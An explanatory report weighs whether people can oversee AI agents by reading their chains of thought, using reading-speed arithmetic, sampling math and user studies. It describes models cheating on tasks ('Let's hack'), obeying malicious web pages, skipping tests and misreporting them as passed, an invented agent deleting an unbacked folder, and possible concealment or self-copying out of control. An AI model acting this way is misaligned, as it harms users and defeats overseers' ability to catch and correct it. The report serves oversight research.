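# Can people keep pace with AI reasoning by reading a model's visible thoughts?

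## What a model's visible thoughts are and why people read them

Many AI systems write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer a question or take an action. Developers, safety researchers and some users read this text, hoping to catch mistakes or harmful plans before they do damage. How reasonable that hope is depends on what the text is, who can see it and how quickly people can read it.

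The AI systems in this report are language models, programs that read and write text in tokens. A token is a short piece of text, averaging about three quarters of a word in English. The model writes one token at a time. It computes how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A reasoning model is a language model that a developer has trained to write a chain of thought, text that works through the problem, before it answers. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a command line.

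An invented case shows how these fit together. An employee asks an agent to free some space on a firm's shared disk. The agent writes in its reasoning that the disk is 97 percent full, so it makes sense to list the largest folders. It runs a command that lists them and finds a 400-gigabyte folder that nobody has opened for two years. It then writes that deleting this folder would finish the task, and that there is no sign of a second copy, but the name suggests that the firm no longer needs it. It deletes the folder and tells the employee that it has freed 400 gigabytes by removing unused files.

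The transcript of this run is the full record, containing the instruction, both passages of reasoning, the two commands with their results, and the report. The passages of reasoning are the chain of thought, or the agent's visible thoughts, and only they mention the missing second copy. An employee who reads the report learns that the disk has room again, but must read the chain of thought to learn what the deletion put at risk. If the employee had read about the missing copy just before the agent ran the command, they could have prevented the deletion.

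### Raw reasoning and summaries

Most customers of the large AI companies cannot read a model's raw chain of thought and get at most a summary. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation as of November 2026, no setting returns the raw text from its Claude models. A different model writes the summary, and on newer Claude models the summary is blank unless the customer requests it. The customer's software receives the full reasoning in encrypted form and must return it unchanged so that the model can continue from it. OpenAI also withholds the raw text, which can run to tens of thousands of tokens for a single response, and provides summaries on request. Google returns only summaries of its Gemini models' reasoning.

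Some of these companies used to be more open. When Anthropic introduced extended thinking, it showed the raw text and gave trust as one of its reasons. Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning, but for the Claude 4 models Anthropic switched to summaries and offered the full text only by special arrangement. Google made a similar change to Gemini, despite protests from developers who had used the raw text to debug their software. VentureBeat reported that Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, called the change "purely cosmetic" and said very few users of the Gemini app read the thoughts.

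There is a safety argument for keeping the raw text private. In its issue brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, declines to recommend publication because public scrutiny would tempt developers to train their models to write presentable thoughts, which are less useful as evidence.

That leaves the developers' own staff and the outsiders they admit. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has worked with the full reasoning of OpenAI models. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily asked the institute to process this reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, which the institute said made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Terms for other outsiders vary. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't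 look independent at all* (2026) describes four research groups that OpenAI has invited to examine its models, one of them under an agreement that lets OpenAI withhold information to protect intellectual property. People with access may not do all the reading themselves. The researchers who investigated a July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to other AI agents.

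Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the exception. OpenAI's hosted models don't expose their raw reasoning, but its open-weight models do, and *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass that reasoning on.

The difference matters for oversight. A summary of the full-disk case might accurately read "checked folder sizes and removed an old archive" and still leave out the only line worth reading.

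### Why hard tasks push reasoning into the text

The best-known case for reading the raw text is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK institute and elsewhere. It gives two reasons. On hard tasks, a model needs the text as working memory to store intermediate results. Models also tend to write out their reasoning even when a task doesn't require it.

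The claim about working memory follows from the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models:

1. The network turns each token of the text into a list of numbers and passes the numbers up through a fixed stack of layers.
2. Each layer computes new numbers for a token from what the layer below produced for that token and for the tokens before it. Information therefore moves upward through the layers and forward through the text, never back down.
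3. At the top of the stack the model produces the next token. One such run is a forward pass.
4. The token that the model has just written enters the next pass at the bottom of the stack, so every layer can use it. Writing it down is the only way to carry a result from a high layer to a lower one.

Suppose a network has 100 layers and a calculation needs 250 steps, each of which depends on the one before and takes up one layer. A single pass has room for 100 of them, however long the text is, because extra text adds width and no height. To get through all 250 the model must make three passes, and between them it must put its intermediate results into tokens. (The numbers are invented, and real steps do not map so neatly onto layers.)

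Anthropic's documentation gives a small example of such a chain, in which Claude finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. Dividing 1071 by 462 leaves a remainder of 147, dividing 462 by 147 leaves 21, and dividing 147 by 21 leaves 0, so the answer is 21. Each division needs the remainder from the one before. A model may manage three such steps without writing them down, but larger numbers can require more divisions, and eventually the model doesn't have enough layers to do them all.

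So for hard enough tasks, some of the information a model uses has to appear in its text. People may still be unable to understand it, since a model could in principle use words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't, because they first learn language from human writing and keep its habits. They acknowledge that a chain of thought might contain harmless reasoning while the incriminating part stays in the model's layers. They also leave open whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning. Deleting a folder takes no planning or concealment, but they think difficult reasoning is probably needed for acts that take both, such as sabotage or a model copying itself out of its developer's control.

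The other reason to read a model's thoughts is that models tend to state their intentions in them. Korbak and colleagues point to experiments in which models that were cheating on a task or obeying a malicious web page wrote things like "Let's hack" or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". This is partly because developers of reasoning models typically reward the final answer and do not score the chain of thought, so models are under little direct pressure to make it look innocent. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk based on the paper, Korbak added that models often fail to keep information out of their reasoning even when told to. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, supports this with tests that found little such control across leading models. Still, a habit is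 weaker support than a necessity, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the misbehavior caught so far came to light because the models had to write it down, and how much because they happened to.

Both grounds have become less secure since 2025. A network that could send its numbers through the same 100 layers three times before writing a token could perform 300 consecutive steps, so it would no longer need the text for the 250-step calculation. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays, at third hand, a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses such a technique, called "recurrent depth". This is weak evidence and concerns only one model, but there is better evidence for the general trend. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), which Korbak co-wrote, reports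 that some architectural changes make models better at reasoning without written text, and so does making the underlying model better at predicting text. Training by reward and training on text from other models can both increase a model's control over what it writes. The team calls its measures imperfect, but it expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. OpenAI has itself relied on this kind of monitoring, so it had no obvious reason to want that result.

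In their 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues define a chain-of-thought monitor as an automated system that flags suspicious passages, with closer review as one possible response. Their argument supports having something read the text, but it does not show that people can do the reading.

### Wiener's worry about speed

People doubted that humans could supervise fast machines long before language models existed. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised such doubts in a lecture in December 1959. In the version published in *Science* the following May, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that human criticism of a machine may have no effect until long after the criticism has stopped being relevant.

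Wiener argued against the belief that people can always step in because a machine contains only what they put into it. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but objected that this understanding can come after the machine has finished. Similarly, a driver who reacts too slowly may understand the situation only after the car has hit a wall. Wiener also cited checkers programs of his day that adjusted their own strategy and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could clearly outplay the person who had programmed them.

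An off switch does not solve this. Wiener compared people supervising a machine that handles its data faster than they can follow to patients with locomotor ataxia. These patients may have sound muscles and motor nerves, but they cannot stand up because they cannot sense their body's position. Similarly, the supervisors can stop the machine, but "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

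The delay can last months. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A delay matters if it keeps people from understanding the problem before the damage is done. Where they cannot understand it in time, Wiener advised making quite sure beforehand that the purpose put into the machine is the one its owners really want.

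He also wrote that automatic programming takes away the operator's understanding of many of the stages by which a machine reaches its conclusions. A chain of thought appears to restore some of that understanding in plain language, but it does not address the machine's speed.

### The argument against relying on human readers

Wiener's point about timing, joined to three others about the reader and the text, gives an argument with four premises:

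1. Models write more than people can read.
2. Readers miss much of what they read.
3. The text may omit what matters.
4. Acts happen before reading ends.

Conclusion: human reading alone cannot be the safeguard.

For a reader to stop a harmful act, the text has to contain some sign of it, and the reader has to reach that passage, recognize the sign, and intervene in time. The chance of stopping the act is the product of the chances of success at each stage, given that the earlier stages succeeded. If each of the four stages succeeds 80 percent of the time (an invented figure, and perhaps a generous one), the reader stops the act about 41 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Moderate failure rates at every stage are therefore enough for the conclusion to follow, even if no premise holds in an extreme form.

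A reader who stops 41 harmful acts out of 100 is well worth having. The conclusion is only that a developer cannot rely on that reader alone when an agent does dangerous work, because another safeguard has to deal with the other 59.

The remedies differ as well. More readers can cover more text, and better training may help them notice more of it, but neither will recover a sentence that the model never wrote. A fast enough program, used in place of human readers, can read everything before the agent acts, but if the chain of thought leaves out something important, the program will miss it too.

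## How much faster models write than people read

Keeping pace with a model can mean reading as much as it writes, or reading in time to stop a mistake. A team that reads all of Monday's transcripts by Friday has kept up with the volume, but it is too late to stop an agent from deleting a folder on Monday. A user who, just before the deletion, reads the line saying the folder's backup is missing is in time, even if he never reads the rest. The first premise, that models write more than people can read, is about volume and can be tested mostly with arithmetic.

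### How fast people read

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Adults who read English non-fiction silently average 238 words a minute, and most fall between 175 and 300. They average slightly more for fiction, 260, because its words are shorter. Older adults and people who read English as a second language are slower.

The more familiar figure is 300 words a minute, and some of the research behind it used very easy text. Brysbaert describes a test in which university students read 30-word paragraphs at a sixth-grade level and marked the word that didn't fit in each, such as "flower" in a story about someone who forgot to stop at the flower store for shoes. They read about 309 words a minute. Two similar tests with harder, college-level paragraphs produced much lower rates: 212 words a minute on one, and on the other 154 for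 students in 1928 and 130 for students in 1978.

Someone checking a model's reasoning does something similar when they look for the sentence that doesn't belong in a difficult text. The comparison is loose, since ticking off words also takes time, but it suggests that 238 words a minute is too high an estimate for this kind of work. Reading speed may also depend on the reader's purpose. The researcher Carver put the rate at 138 words a minute for memorizing a text, 200 for learning it well enough to pass a multiple-choice test, 450 for skimming and 650 for scanning for particular words. Brysbaert doubts this scheme and sees evidence only for a difference between reading and scanning.

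All these rates are for prose. Someone checking code has to follow a value from one file to the next and work out what the program does with it, and someone checking a technical argument has to redo some of its steps. Both are presumably slower than reading an article, by an amount that depends on the material and the checker. The calculations below all use 238 words a minute, which favors the human readers.

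Speed reading doesn't narrow the gap much. The eye takes in text during brief stops and jumps from one stop to the next. By a rough estimate that Brysbaert cites, a reader sees seven or eight letters clearly at each stop and makes about four stops a second. At seven letters a stop, that comes to 1,680 letters a minute, or 280 words of five letters and a space. To read 4,500 words a minute, which a model can easily write, a person would have to take in about 112 letters at every stop, more than a full line of print in most books. A 2016 review by Rayner and colleagues concluded that nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without severely losing understanding. Some researchers have been more hopeful about modest gains, including Buswell, who claimed in 1959 that college students could add 100 to 300 words a minute with no loss of tested comprehension. If he was right, the average reader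 might reach 538 at best.

### How much models write

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, reported in September how much two leading models wrote on its Intelligence Index, a set of tests in areas such as office work, coding and science. At its highest reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote 27,000 tokens per task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 wrote 78,000 and got the same score. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 20,000 words for Astra and 58,500 for Fable. A person would need 85 minutes to read the first and a little over four hours to read the second. These counts include answers and commands as well as reasoning, but a reader would need the answers and commands to make sense of the reasoning.

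Astra's average task cost $3.26. At a hypothetical wage of $30 an hour, paying someone to read through it would cost about $43, or 13 times as much.

According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, Astra wrote 54.3 million tokens in a full run of the tests in a later version of the index. One person reading 40 hours a week would need about 71 weeks to read them all. The median for models in Astra's price range was 72.6 million tokens.

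Models don't necessarily write more with each generation. On a separate index of coding tasks, Artificial Analysis found that Astra used a third as many tokens per task as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That cuts the number of readers needed by two thirds, but a task that would have taken one person four hours to read still takes 80 minutes.

Writing speed depends on the model and hardware, and reported speeds vary even for the same model. Three Artificial Analysis pages list Astra at 71, 54 and 45 tokens a second at its highest setting, perhaps because the service was busier at some times. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Claude Opus 5 writes 52.8 tokens a second and has a fast mode at about 2.5 times that speed. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*, from the same site, gives 204 tokens a second for one of Google's mid-tier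 models.

Models can write much faster on specialized hardware. In *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026), OpenAI claims that its smaller coding model generates more than 1,000 tokens a second on hardware from the chip maker Cerebras.

Multiplying tokens per second by 45 (60 seconds times three quarters of a word per token) gives words per minute. The last column divides the result by 238.

| Model | Tokens a second | Words a minute | Readers for one agent that never stops writing |
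| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest setting | 45 to 71 | 2,000 to 3,200 | 9 to 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53 | 2,400 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5, fast mode | about 130 | 5,900 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 204 | 9,200 | 39 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark on Cerebras | over 1,000 | over 45,000 | over 189 |

In tests by Artificial Analysis, Astra at its highest setting took 214 seconds to start answering a question, compared with a median of 16 seconds for models in its price range. If it spends most of that time writing out reasoning, at 45 to 71 tokens a second, it produces between 7,000 and 11,000 words before the answer starts. Someone with access to the raw text would need 30 to 48 minutes to read what the model wrote in three and a half minutes.

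### How many readers it would take

Agents don't write all the time. They wait for programs to finish, for web pages to load and for people to reply. The number of people who have to be reading at any moment is therefore:

readers needed = agents × share of time spent writing × words a minute ÷ reading rate

At 100 tokens a second, which is faster than Astra but slower than the fast mode of Claude Opus 5, a model writes 4,500 words a minute. Keeping up with one agent that writes nonstop at this speed would take about 19 people reading 238 words a minute. At the rates from the two harder reading tests, 130 to 212 words a minute, it would take 21 to 35 people. Even at Buswell's hopeful 538 words a minute, it would take more than eight.

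Suppose a company runs 1,200 such agents and each writes a tenth of the time. The company needs 1,200 × 0.1 × 4,500 ÷ 238, or about 2,270, people reading at every moment. The agents can work through nights and weekends, while a person who works 40 hours a week covers less than a quarter of its 168 hours. To cover the whole week, the company needs about 9,500 employees, not counting cover for holidays.

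The formula counts only what the model writes, but a reader may also have to look at a long error log to judge whether one sentence of reasoning makes sense.

Some agents write slowly enough for a person to read everything they produce. An agent that runs at the speed of Claude Opus 5 but writes only a tenth of the time averages about 238 words a minute, which is as fast as one person can read. A user who did nothing else all day could keep up with one such agent, but she would fall behind if she started a second.

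Companies that develop AI run far more than two agents at once. In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on its internal use of agents. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. If each agent wrote a tenth of the time at the speed of Claude Opus 5, keeping up with them all would take about 30,000 people reading at all times, one per agent.

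The tenth is a guess, but another of Anthropic's figures allows a rough check without it. Mint reports that the platform's agents made more than a billion decisions that month. With 30,000 agents, that averages one decision per agent about every 80 seconds. If an agent writes only 50 words before each decision, about three short sentences, the month's output is 50 billion words. A full-time reader, working 160 hours a month, gets through about 2.3 million, so the company would need about 22,000 of them. The 50 words are also a guess, and a low one for a reasoning model. Even at five words per decision, the company would need more than 2,000 readers.

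Hiring that many readers would defeat much of the purpose of using agents. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes one future Anthropic has sketched, in which a company of 100 people could do the work of an organization of 100,000. Such a company would not have 2,000 people to do the reading, let alone 22,000.

### Why unread text piles up

If readers are slower than the agents, their backlog grows without limit. Suppose one person reads 238 words a minute and follows one agent that writes 4,500 words a minute without pause. The backlog grows by 4,262 words a minute and reaches about two million words after an eight-hour day. The reader would need another 18 working days to clear it, even if the agent stopped writing.

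If the agents write W words a minute and the readers read R, the backlog after t minutes is (W − R) × t words. It grows as long as W is larger than R. To stop the growth, the company has to slow the agents down, add readers or leave some of the text unread.

A burst of writing is less of a problem than a steady flow. If the agent writes for one hour and then stops, it produces 270,000 words, which one person can read in 19 hours. An investigator with a week or two can therefore read everything one agent wrote in an afternoon.

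A team with just enough readers to match the average flow of transcripts will still fall behind, because agents write unevenly. A reader with nothing to do on Monday morning can't save those hours for the afternoon, when 30 transcripts arrive together. The simplest mathematical model of a queue assumes a single reader, transcripts that arrive at random moments and reading times that vary randomly around an average. If the work takes up a share u of the reader's time, the average number of transcripts waiting or being read is u ÷ (1 − u). That average is 4 transcripts when the reader is busy 80 percent of the time, 19 at 95 percent and 99 at 99 percent. At 100 percent, it grows without limit.

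Real transcripts don't arrive quite so randomly, but the same pattern applies to teams. The 19 readers for one nonstop agent would spend 99.5 percent of their time reading, so if one were out sick for a day, the rest would fall behind.

### Reading only a sample

One objection is that nobody needs to read everything. A tax office audits only some returns, but it catches some cheats and deters others. If the company with 1,200 agents reads a random 1 percent of its transcripts in full, it needs about 23 readers at a time instead of 2,270, and a large company could afford 23.

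The company's chance of finding a harm depends on how often the harm occurs. If exactly one transcript contains something bad, the chance that the company reads it is 1 percent. If n transcripts do, the chance of missing each one is 0.99, so the chance of reading at least one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 10 percent for 10 bad transcripts, 63 percent for 100 and 95 percent for 300. These figures assume that readers recognize every bad transcript they read. If they recognize only 80 percent, the chance of catching at least one of 100 falls to 55 percent.

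The 63 percent is only the chance of finding at least one bad transcript. On average, a company that reads 1 percent of its transcripts finds one of every 100 bad ones its agents produce and leaves the other 99 unread.

Reading a sample of transcripts is good enough for some harms. Suppose a coding agent habitually skips a slow test and then reports that it passed. Each instance does a little damage, and the habit appears in hundreds of transcripts. Once a reader finds one instance, the company can search the other transcripts for more and fix the agent. Sampling also works for invented citations, small amounts of wasted money and careless handling of customer data, as long as no single case is a disaster.

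A random sample can also show roughly how common a problem is, but it can't rule the problem out. Suppose the company reads 1,000 of its 100,000 transcripts and finds nothing wrong. If 300 of the 100,000 were bad, a sample of that size would still miss all of them about one time in 20. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the company can conclude only that fewer than about 300 transcripts are bad.

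Sampling is a poor defense against an act that does great damage the first time. If an agent deletes the only copy of a firm's accounts, sends its customer records to a stranger or copies itself to an outside computer, the chance that the sample includes that transcript is 1 percent. To raise the chance to 95 percent, the company would have to read 95 percent of all transcripts, which would again require hiring thousands of people. Even when the sample includes the right transcript, the reader may open it only after the damage is done.

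Sampling is weaker still against harm that agents spread over several transcripts. One agent might collect passwords during a seemingly routine check, and another might use them a day later during seemingly routine maintenance. If a reader must see both transcripts to spot the problem, and the company picks each independently with a 1 percent chance, it will pick both one time in 10,000. If both agents belong to the same project, the company can restore the 1 percent chance by sampling whole projects instead and reading every transcript in each one it picks.

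A company can also read the transcripts that look most dangerous instead of a random sample, but it must first screen all of them. Anthropic uses software for this. According to Mint, one of its systems flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most urgent cases reach people. If each were as long as Claude Fable 5.1's average task in the Intelligence Index, reading all 50 would take about 205 hours, or a week's work for five people. That load is manageable, but the readers depend on the software to pick the right 50.

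## What people notice when they read a model's reasoning

Even if Anthropic's software picked the right 50 transcripts each week and the reviewers had all the time they wanted, they would still have to recognize the sentence that matters. We need experiments, rather than arithmetic, to test the second premise, that readers miss much of what they read.

### Clear reasoning can be false

Written reasoning can be legible without being faithful, or the reverse. Legibility is how easily a person can follow the reasoning, and faithfulness is how far it states what actually produced the answer.

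Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan application. The model writes that the applicant earns $2,000 a month, that repayments would be $900, and that 45 percent of income is too much. This is easy to follow, and the arithmetic is right. But when the bank changes only the applicant's postcode, the model approves the loan. The postcode decided the case, so the reasoning was legible but unfaithful. If the model had written "pc bad, ref, cite inc", short for "postcode bad, refuse, cite income", the note would have been faithful but almost illegible. Detecting the false explanation takes tests on the model, not more careful reading.

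Researchers often measure legibility without human readers. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) uses length, repetition and backtracking, and checks whether a weaker model can continue a half-finished chain of thought. The experiments below use human readers, and in most of them the reasoning contains a mistake that a careful reader could find, which makes the task easier than judging faithfulness.

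### Finding errors in short texts

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) made the most direct comparison of formats in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 solve each of 27 problems in six formats. Nine problems were school arithmetic, nine required facts from several passages and nine were logic puzzles. They kept only problems that GPT-5 got right in all six formats, then inserted one wrong calculation or false premise into some of the texts.

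The readers were 50 people from university classes. In the error-finding part, each saw one problem in all six formats, some with a planted error and some without, and had to identify the faulty step or say there was none.

| Format | Readers' overall favorite | Flagged an error in a clean text | Located the planted error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
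| Smaller subproblems, solved in order | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

The most popular format, a plan followed by its execution, was among the worst for finding errors. With plain reasoning, readers located the most errors and flagged the fewest error-free texts. The subproblem format only partly fits the lesson that simpler is better, because readers located nearly as many errors with it as with plain reasoning, though they flagged almost three times as many error-free texts.

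Each reader judged each format only once, so the two error rates for a format are based on just 50 judgments in total. False alarm rates of 7.7 and 20.8 percent would fit two mistakes in 26 clean texts and five in 24, and a repeat of the study could easily reverse that order. The gap between 95.5 and 57.1 percent is harder to explain by chance.

Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also found that people can like a format that doesn't help them. He recruited 80 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to check a model's answers to school math problems. Half the answers were wrong. One group read ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The other read self-contained steps, each with its goal and premises, and could click to see which earlier steps each one relied on.

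The second group rated its format as easier to use and more useful. It correctly judged 62 percent of the answers, against 68 percent for the group with ordinary reasoning, but the difference was not statistically significant. Random guessing would have scored 50 percent. The structured texts were about three times as long, which Schröppel suggests may have canceled out their benefits. The model had made the errors itself, and they may have been harder to spot than the single planted errors in the Lim study.

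Even the best false alarm rate in the table would be a burden in practice, where most transcripts are fine. If one transcript in 1,000 contains a serious error, a reader who flags 7.7 percent of clean ones will raise about 77 false alarms per 1,000. At 20.8 percent, the reader will raise about 208. Someone then has to check every flagged transcript to find the one with the serious error.

### Missing steps, confident wording and trust

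Readers are worst at noticing what a model has left out. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 online workers one case each. Each case included a picture, a short description of a social situation, and a model's reasoning and verdict on whether the behavior was acceptable. They asked the workers whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The workers flagged 69.0 percent of the texts with a planted contradiction and 66.3 percent of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4 percent of those that skipped a critical step. They also flagged 15.5 percent of the texts without errors, so some of the correct flags were probably guesses.

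An omission is harder to notice than a contradiction because the reader doesn't have two conflicting sentences to compare. Suppose the agent with the full disk writes only that it will delete the folder because nobody has opened it for two years. The reader has to think of the backup unprompted.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have thought a missing step was too obvious to need stating. Still, missing steps matter because they are common. They were the most frequent type of error when the team examined unaltered reasoning from six models, appearing in roughly 56 to 68 percent of the texts.

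Confident wording made readers less critical. Participants flagged an error in 47.0 percent of texts with neutral wording, but in 40.5 percent of texts with phrases such as "without doubt". These averages appear to include texts without errors, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms. But the effect was largest for omissions, which readers were already bad at spotting.

Participants who missed an error rated their trust in the model at 3.12 on a seven-point scale, almost as high as the 3.23 from people who read reasoning without errors. Those who noticed an error rated their trust at 1.99. Noticing the error may not have caused the lower trust, since people who already distrust AI may look harder for mistakes. Still, a reviewer who reports feeling comfortable with a transcript may have missed an error in it.

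Showing people a model's reasoning can also make them defer to the model when they have reason not to. In an experiment in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had relevant information that they knew the AI lacked. They agreed with the AI 77.3 percent of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3 percent when they saw a brief version and 81.7 percent with a long one. The increase is only about four points, but a safeguard should improve people's judgment, and here they gave their own knowledge less weight.

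Knowing the subject offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested decisions about tutoring and found that written reasoning made participants more likely to follow an AI's wrong suggestions. In several versions of the task, however, experienced tutors followed these suggestions less often than participants recruited through Prolific did.

### Telling which step led to the next

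An investigator may also want to know why a model did something. To find out from the text, she has to work out which earlier sentence led to a later one, and people seem to be very bad at this.

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence in a model's reasoning caused a later one. They used two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, that solved school math problems. They deleted a sentence from the reasoning and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause. Then 80 people with university degrees each answered 50 questions, picking the cause from four earlier sentences each time.

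Participants were right 29 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. The best participant scored 48 percent. People who took longer did no better, and neither did those with scientific training or experience with AI. Majority votes were right on only about 40 percent of the questions.

One question was about a runner who does 60-meter sprints. People had to find the earlier sentence that led the model to write "Each sprint is 60 meters". The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without it the model started talking about what to find first. An obvious but incorrect candidate was an earlier sentence that gave the same distance.

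This example also shows that deleting a sentence doesn't reveal its influence if the same information is available elsewhere. The model could still find the distance in the original problem after the researchers deleted the sentence that repeated it. Another weakness is that the test counts a change in the order of the model's remarks as a change of meaning. The 29 percent therefore doesn't mean that people misunderstand 71 percent of what a model writes, but it is reason enough that an investigator who asks why an agent deleted a folder shouldn't assume the most plausible sentence before the deletion explains it.

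### Longer texts and the work of agents

The main limit of this evidence is that it comes from short texts. Those in the Lim study averaged 3.79 steps, while GPT-6 Astra writes about 20,000 words on an average task. A reader can keep four steps in mind at once and check each against the others, which nobody can do with 20,000 words.

Studies suggest that readers struggle with longer texts. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users to diagnose errors in a long chain of thought. Several complained that such chains were too long and repetitive, and four had trouble connecting conclusions to their premises when the model backtracked or corrected itself.

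The team then built ReasonDiag, a tool that marks suspicious steps and draws lines to the later steps that depend on them. Sixteen people tried it on cases that included a 97-step calculation. In another case, which involved baseball statistics, a user noticed that the model wrote that it wasn't sure of a figure and later treated it as established without checking it. Someone who read only the later passage would have had no reason to doubt the figure.

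Users rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for helping them locate errors, but no comparison group worked from the plain text, so the study can't show how much the tool improved their accuracy. In a separate test, its automatic marks caught about 80 percent of the errors, but only 31 percent of the marks were right, so users have to dismiss roughly seven out of ten.

Visual layouts can help with some questions. *ReTrace* (2025) asked people how much of a model's reasoning went into checking its own work. Those who read the raw text were off by a median of 14.6 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for those who saw the reasoning laid out visually. But judging the proportions of a text is easier than judging whether it is right, and a visual layout may help much less with judging whether it is right.

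Better displays of agents' work have so far saved time more than they have prevented mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. In an earlier part of that work, six participants accepted a wrong result because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

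People who oversee coding agents can also fail to check the right things. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 71 attempts to review programs with silent defects. One program, for example, ran normally but handled refunds incorrectly. In 23 attempts, participants made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. Some participants who found revealing evidence still failed to fix the problem. Participants checked more effectively in the second round, so practice may help.

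None of these experiments hid a harmful plan in tens of thousands of words and counted how many readers found it. Readers probably miss more in long transcripts, because their attention fades and the evidence is spread out. But long transcripts also give a model more chances to repeat itself, and a sentence such as "Let's hack" is much easier to recognize than a subtle error in a calculation. The second premise is therefore well supported for omissions and small errors, but less so for openly stated bad intentions, which a reader can catch without following every step if the wording is understandable.

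### How reasoning becomes hard to read

Some models already write passages that people can't understand. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, collect several examples of language drift, their term for a model's movement away from ordinary human usage:

- METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI models, found fragments such as "But forging above" and "Ear illusions" in GPT-5's internal reasoning.
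- Users of Claude have given the name "Claudish" to sentences like "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge.
- DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model, switched between English and Chinese.
- A small model that Sullivan and Koller trained on math problems confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it.

Shifted meanings may be the most dangerous of these for a reader, because the words look normal. Mixed languages are the easiest to deal with, since a bilingual reader or a translation program can help. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) note in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* that researchers still disagree about how the mixing affects performance.

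A model's reasoning can drift from plain English when training rewards only the final answer, as is usual. If the answer is right, training makes the whole text more likely, including any odd wording. Shorthand that leads to a right answer gets the same reward as plain English, so it can spread, much as abbreviations do in someone's private notes. When developers instead train a model to imitate complete examples, including their reasoning, training discourages unusual wording because it matches the examples less closely.

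Sullivan and Koller prove that imitation limits how far a model can drift, while rewarding only its answers does not. A particular model trained with rewards may still drift very little. In their experiments, models drifted more under reward training than under imitation when the task was new to them. Models trained separately from the same starting model also developed different habits, so a reader who has learned one model's shorthand may have to learn another's from scratch.

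They also claim that developers can't limit drift without limiting performance. Their proof is weaker support for this than it sounds, because of how they define drift:

drift = the average over prompts of D(human ‖ model)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the model's probabilities match those of human writing, across the reasoning and the answer together. It grows very large when the model almost never produces something that people do produce. Suppose people get a question wrong 10 percent of the time. As a model's error rate on that question approaches zero, its measured drift from human writing grows without limit, even if it reasons in perfect English that is easy to read.

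Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their proof can come entirely from the answers. They respond that if a model wrote humanlike wrong reasoning on problems people can't solve and then gave right answers, it would have to be using the words in a new sense. That may be true of such problems, but it doesn't show that the reasoning must become unreadable wherever performance improves.

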